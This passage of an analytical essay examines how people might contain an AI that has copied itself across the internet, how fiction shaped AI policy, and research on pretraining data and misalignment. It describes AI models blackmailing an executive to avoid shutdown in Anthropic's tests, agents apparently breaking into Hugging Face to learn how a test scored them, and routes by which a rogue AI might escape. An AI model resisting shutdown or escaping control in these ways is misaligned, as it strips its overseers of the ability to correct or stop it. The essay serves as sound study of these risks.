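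Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, which Collins had challenged the essay's readers to do. One option is to attack the system that looks up internet addresses, since 12 organisations, nine of them American, run its central servers. But other computers keep copies of the directory that would work for about a day, and a capable AI might not need it. Disconnecting the physical network would be more thorough. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that closing the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but he considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

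Vermeer concludes that even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, and people would then have to destroy it without using the internet. This is correct for an AI that has copied itself onto many computers, though a single AI split across them would lose the connections it needs to think. Long-distance connections would also slow its thinking, which gives an AI good reason not to depend on them. Vermeer is therefore probably right to plan for an AI that spreads by copying itself.

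Vermeer's third option is to send other programs after the AI. "Digital vermin" would multiply on the computers it uses and consume its processing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them and their effects are speculative. A hunter that is free enough to beat a rogue AI may also be free enough to go rogue itself, a problem Pollack and Erythrina run into in *True Names*. A kill switch in the vermin would let people get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

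The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI has to take computing power from people who are trying to stop it from doing so. The hunter might still fail, because the rogue AI survives if even one copy of it does.

Vermeer suggests combining the methods, with hunters first, then an internet shutdown to limit the AI's movements, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because hunters that travel over the internet could not reach the AI after the shutdown. He doubts that even a combination would be enough, and concludes that people should prepare together before a crisis and try hard to prevent one.

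His pessimism depends heavily on one of his starting assumptions, that the AI no longer needs people to keep its computers running.

### Power, repairs and chips

No AI in 2026 meets that assumption. Electricity is its most urgent need, since a computer without power stops at once. Data centres typically have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. After that, somebody has to deliver more fuel or restore the grid. But one copy of a model uses little electricity. The four chips that run the compressed Mistral Large 4 draw roughly as much as three or four American homes. Cutting off large data centres would take away nearly all of a rogue AI's computing power, but a few small installations could keep running.

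Repairs are less urgent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required major work by engineers. An AI could presumably work around broken parts in the same way for a while. But software can't replace a failed chip, pump or transformer, so each permanent fault would leave the AI with less working hardware.

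Of the things it needs, an AI could go longest without new chips. If 5% of its chips failed each year and it could get no replacements, about half would still be working after 13 years, so refusing to make more chips would be a slow way to shut it down. But the AI could not make chips itself. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, and both rely on suppliers all over the world. Factories now have plenty of robots, but no network can run the whole supply chain without people, so Cahn's objection that computers can't make their own parts still holds.

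A shortage of hardware would limit an AI's ability to improve itself long before it threatened the AI's survival. Lautier reports that Mistral trained its model on 3,800 chips, which could run about 950 copies of the compressed version at four chips each. An escaped copy with only four chips would need 950 months, or about 79 years, to do the work that 3,800 chips do in a month, even if four chips had enough memory for it. The AI might rewrite some of its software or find a more efficient way to train, so the figure doesn't prove that it could not improve. But it could hardly match the rapid growth of Skynet or Clippy without first getting hold of a large data centre, which would already have an owner.

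People who trust in this hardware have a strong case if its owners know what is happening and want the AI to stop, but a weaker one otherwise. A technician who replaces a broken server usually doesn't know what programs will run on it, and ELOPe's helpers in *Avogadro Corp* maintain a rogue AI in this way. Owners also have their own reasons to keep the computers on. Vermeer lists finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial machinery among the things an internet shutdown would harm, and RAND's participants worried about the side effects of almost everything they wanted to turn off. This harm is the *C* of the shutdown rule, and it would be high even if the AI had made no threats.

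Vox argues that in the worst cases people probably could not turn off a rogue AI, because it would copy itself to many servers before they acted. It adds that such an AI might also take desperate measures to protect itself, and cites tests in which versions of Claude resorted to blackmail. Those tests took place before release, while Anthropic had full control of the model. They show that an AI may act to prevent its own shutdown, but not that it could keep a data centre running against its owner's wishes.

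The two sides are often talking about different stages of an AI's spread. Vox and Vermeer describe an AI that has already spread, and Vermeer's can also maintain itself. Those who point to plugs and power cables usually have in mind an AI that is still in its maker's buildings, where turning it off is easy and likely to work. The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, since OpenAI could still act against its agents nine days after the attack began. But it also supports their critics, because nobody at OpenAI knew during those nine days that there was a reason to act.

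In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. The plan would extend people's control to copies of an AI that had already escaped. At present, an escaped AI keeps running until somebody finds it and turns it off. With 30-day licences, it would stop within that time unless somebody renewed them, wherever its chips were. The plan builds a shared weakness into the hardware, much as the Xerox researchers gave every segment of their worm a command to stop.

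The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of this technology could not yet withstand a sophisticated attack, and that every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part. The licensing office would also become an attractive target for a rogue AI and for anyone who wanted to turn off another country's computers. The plan would not affect chips sold before it came into force, many of which would keep running for years.

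## What the stories have done outside fiction

Researchers at Xerox took the name "worm" for what they had built from John Brunner, but the best-known effect of this kind of fiction was on the American government. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched a film about a computer that nobody could safely switch off, and fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. Many accounts say the film led to the directive, but documents from the time only partly support this.

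### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), schoolboy David Lightman has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California, to find a games company. He reaches WOPR, a computer that controls America's nuclear missiles, and starts what he thinks is a game. WOPR can't distinguish the game from a war and tries to win it. It learns from its own simulations, but it stays inside one mountain in Colorado, so it is not a distributed AI like Skynet or P-1. Its operators still can't disconnect it, because the missiles will launch if it stops working. Lightman and WOPR's designer get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

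The usual account of what happened next comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan. He writes in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) that Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, the night after it opened. On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine, Reagan described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen the film, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. According to an excerpt from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* at Barnes & Noble, Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think", memos, working groups and studies followed, and Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

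Kaplan's book is the source of the story in MEL Magazine, The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. The number of articles that tell it therefore adds little to the evidence for it.

The CIA's files contain a draft of the directive, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a covering note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. The draft extended the old policy to computers, described in the note as a significant change of scope.

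The president's recent viewing of *WarGames* could explain both this change and its timing, but the film appears in neither the draft nor the note, and other people had reasons to want the same change. The National Security Agency, which protects the government's communications and intercepts other countries', wrote the group's first draft. The finished directive made the agency's director the national manager for the security of both telecommunications and computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) justifies the change by stating that the two technologies were merging and that foreign powers were already exploiting them.

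That summer the press also reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee, the 414s, had broken into computers at several institutions, including the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Journalists called it "the *WarGames* case". In September a House subcommittee opened hearings on computer security, and its chairman, Dan Glickman, began by showing about four minutes of the film. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that NSDD-145 agreed with the main recommendations of the subcommittee's report. The film may therefore have influenced policy in more than one way, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of Reagan's evening at Camp David.

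According to FindLaw's summary of Kaplan, a small group of scientists had worried about the problem since the first days of the ARPANET. One of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had helped with the film. When the screenwriters doubted that a boy could telephone a military computer, Ware told them it was possible, because some officers worked from home at weekends and needed a way in. Ware had been publishing warnings since 1967, sixteen years before the president learned of the problem through the film.

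Kaplan gives good evidence that the film led Reagan to ask his question, and that the question set officials to work. But the directive might have existed without the film. The NSA, Congress and real hackers were all adding to the pressure for a new policy, so the government would probably have replaced the 1977 one within a few years anyway.

The most direct written trace of *WarGames* is in a House committee's 1984 report on the first federal law against computer crime. The committee described the film's automatic dialling as realistic, but Congress had by then been studying computer crime for about a decade.

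All these measures addressed how Lightman got into WOPR, not the part of the film closest to *Colossus*, in which a computer controls weapons and can't be disconnected. Reagan may have cared more about that part. The Washington Times (2018) reports that the film troubled him because he feared an accidental nuclear launch, and connects this fear with his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. But he had announced the initiative in March 1983, more than two months before he saw *WarGames*, so the film can only have strengthened a view he already held.

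### *Dead Reckoning* and Biden's order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had recently watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about what could go wrong with AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

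Reed, who was a witness, said that the film added to Biden's concerns, but not that it led to the order. Many headlines made stronger claims. Reed also described other things that had impressed Biden, including faked pictures of Biden and his dog, and software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

The policy did not originate with the film, which opened in July 2023. Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies that May, and nine days after the film opened, the White House announced that it was already preparing an executive order. One clause of the order recalls the Entity by including models that could evade human control through deception in the definition of potentially dangerous models. But researchers had been discussing that danger for years, so officials did not need the film to learn of it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day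 back in office in January 2025.

The evidence is stronger for Reagan than for Biden, because Kaplan identifies the question Reagan asked, the person who had to answer it and the answer. Nobody has reported that Biden asked anyone to find out whether the Entity was possible.

### What the public fears

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reports a survey of just over 1,000 people in Britain about eight common stories of what AI will do, four hopeful and four frightening. One of the frightening ones was an uprising in which AI takes power from people. Respondents were more concerned than excited about six of the eight, including two of the hopeful ones. The exceptions were that AI would make life easier and help people live longer. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

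The survey recorded how people reacted to descriptions of these stories. It can't show that their fears came from novels and films, because the researchers didn't compare people who had seen many such films with people who had seen few.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had made that kind of comparison a year earlier, in a study of attitudes to autonomous weapons in the United States. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The films may have changed their minds, but people who already distrust machines may also enjoy such films.

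In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare (cited in Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). The concern was therefore growing well before ChatGPT. Films might have contributed to it, as might real progress in AI, but a count of articles can't separate their effects.

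An experiment can give better evidence, because the researchers decide who reads what. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after reading articles. Most of the 815 participants read neutral articles, and describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Another 97 of the 815 read articles that warned of catastrophe, and came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the lower opinion was very strong, since the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if people's views had changed than if they had not.

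The result was inconclusive for one set of questions about losing control, which included the statement that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. The researchers used different statements before and after the reading and had only 97 participants, both of which would have made a small change harder to detect. Participants may also have already made up their minds about whether such systems could be turned off.

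The participants read non-fiction, so the experiment shows only that a text can change opinions of AI within an hour. A novel might have a smaller effect, because readers know it is made up, or a larger one, because they spend ten hours reading it.

### "Skynet Day"

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an Associated Press article carried by WTOP described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July. That was the day many people reacted to the attack, which had ended nine days earlier.

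The article acknowledges that the films' Skynet "is not at hand", and the comparison is partly fair because containment did fail. But Skynet attacks to survive, whereas these agents were apparently trying to find out how a test scored them. Someone guided by Skynet would watch for an AI that fears or hates people, and could overlook one that breaks into a company to get a better test score.

Officials have borrowed from the same films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", by which he meant that weapons able to decide to kill could be built before people had agreed on the law or the rules for them. He used the name to identify the problem quickly, not to predict how such weapons would behave.

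### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, as if these were cases that had happened. Storytellers pick details because they make a good story, whether or not they are likely. Yudkowsky thought that saying "it won't be exactly like the film" was not enough, because people who say this still start from the film and adjust, when they should start from what they know about AI.

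His point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone gives a danger a 5% chance of being real, and a studio would have made its film about the danger either way. The film is then no evidence about the danger, and the estimate should stay at 5%. *WarGames* was slightly different, because its writers checked with an expert whether the telephone break-in was possible. Suppose they were certain to keep the break-in if he confirmed it, and had only an even chance of keeping it if he didn't. Seeing it in the finished film should then raise a 5% estimate to about 9.5%. Most of that evidence comes from the expert, so it would be better to ask him directly.

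The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that stories can still suggest possibilities. People can't estimate the chance of something they have never thought of, and a film can make them think of it. After seeing *WarGames*, for example, Reagan asked whether its plot could really happen, and Vessey based his answer on a week's enquiry into real computers, not on the film.

This reply is right, but fiction also affects which possibilities governments investigate, as Bostrom's good-story bias would predict. In 1980 a faulty chip costing less than a dollar caused the American warning system to report Soviet missiles that didn't exist. The fault was as dangerous as a teenage hacker, but a much less likely subject for a film. A government that investigated only the dangers its president had seen in films would miss most faults like this one.

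People also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film, though a film is not evidence either way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI. It finds that the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto argues for developing AI as fast as possible, associates his critics' views with Frankenstein and the Terminator.

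In another of the manifestos, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an "off switch", meaning an international ability to halt AI development. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that visions like these narrow the choices governments consider. They studied one text from each of three camps, so they can show how campaigners argue, but not that any government dropped an option because of those arguments.

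### How fiction could affect a language model

In Branwen's story, HQU suspects that it is a fictional AI. A real language model could come to behave like a fictional AI without any such suspicion, because of how companies train it.

In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of character usually behave. If a passage begins with an AI discovering that engineers plan to switch it off, a model trained on a lot of science fiction should predict that the AI will resist. In the next stage, post-training, the company trains the model to answer as a helpful assistant. Because the assistant is also an AI, the model may act like the AIs in its pretraining text when it encounters a situation that post-training didn't cover. Researchers call the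 result *self-fulfilling misalignment* because people's descriptions of misaligned AIs, which act against what their makers want, would help to produce a real one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of Mistral Large 4, and read about 550 billion word fragments. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms, including HAL 9000, to remove documents that mentioned AI. The last two read the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's added documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed AIs behaving well in similar situations.

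The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on Agent-4 in the scenario story *AI 2027*, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The researchers wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

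| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The most impressive result is in the bottom row, where adding 1% of text about well-behaved AIs cut the misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Text about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect overall and none on those questions.

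A model that chose at random would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text did only a little better. It had hardly any preference between aligned and misaligned choices, and the documents about aligned AIs gave it one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on almost no text about AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the usual amount. Something in ordinary writing about AI seems to have made misaligned choices more likely.

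The effects partly persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, while the model trained on added documents about aligned AIs did so 9% of the time. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They also found other ways of adding such documents that left a model worse after post-training, so the result seems to depend on how the documents are added as well as how many there are.

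Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI can affect how a model behaves, but not how much of that effect comes from fiction. Their filter removed technical articles, news and ordinary discussion along with novels, and the documents they added included research papers, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction passages and film plots.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has gone further and named science fiction as a likely source of blackmail by its models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read emails from an invented company, Summit Bridge, showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the model threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally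 often, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic had designed the situation to encourage blackmail and says it hasn't seen the behaviour in ordinary use, so these figures don't estimate how often such models would blackmail real people.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour in the test. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, the training that makes Claude more capable might have had a bad side effect, or the training in good behaviour might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the test had Claude acting on its own with access to email. They think that Claude treated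 the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do, and that it most likely learned this from science fiction.

The researchers tried several remedies. The obvious one was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests, but this lowered its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then used a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, which brought the rate down to about 1%.

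The researchers also had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only difficult conversations. Together with other documents about the constitution, they cut one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

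According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the tests. Stories don't fully explain this. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on situations resembling the tests.

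### How strong is the case against science fiction?

One of Anthropic's two main pieces of evidence for its view is a test in which Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name than when the prompt called it Claude. This suggests that post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and that under another name it fell back on a more general idea of how an AI behaves. The test doesn't show where that general idea came from.

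The other evidence is that good stories reduced the blackmail. This shows that fiction can change a model's behaviour, but not that fiction caused the blackmail in the first place. Conversations about other people's dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour, and that doesn't show that Claude resorted to blackmail because the internet had too few such conversations.

Public versions of the claim were less careful. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on X it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Such text includes essays and forum posts as well as stories, but the headlines of both news articles mention only stories. The Next Web called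 the explanation plausible but doubted that anyone could say whether it was complete.

There are at least three other explanations. The simplest is that Claude reasoned its way to blackmail. In one version of the test, the instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and it argued that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could no longer serve them afterward. An AI doesn't need to know about HAL to work out that it can't reach a goal once it has been switched off. It could have learned the method from the many novels and court reports in which people use an affair as leverage.

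Non-fiction may also be responsible. Researchers have written at length about why an advanced AI would resist shutdown, and a model could learn from that writing as easily as from fiction. The filter Tice and colleagues used removed both.

The remaining possibility is the side effect of training for capability, which Kutasov and colleagues think they have largely ruled out. They point out that a model's behaviour improved during further training by trial and error, but they ran that experiment on tasks meant to teach harmlessness, which they describe as the tasks most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result is good evidence that this kind of training wasn't teaching blackmail, but we can infer little from it about training that rewards a model for finishing difficult work by whatever method succeeds.

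A direct test would be to remove science fiction from a model's pretraining data, keep everything else that mentions AI, and see whether the blackmail rate fell. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues did this, and sorting the text would be difficult because summaries, reviews and jokes about Skynet appear throughout the data.

Even less is known about the effects of stories in which an AI spreads across the world's computers. The blackmail test involves only resistance to shutdown, and Kyle's AI doesn't try to copy itself. To find out whether stories like *Terminator 3* or *The Adolescence of P-1* teach models to spread, researchers could train one model on extra stories about AIs that copy themselves, a second on the same amount of fiction about AIs that rebel but stay in one place, and a third on unrelated fiction. They could then give each model a chance to copy itself.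 Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of chip time for each of their models, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $40,000, or $120,000 for three models. They also found that changing only the last tenth of the training produced most of the benefit of aligned documents, so a first attempt might cost much less.
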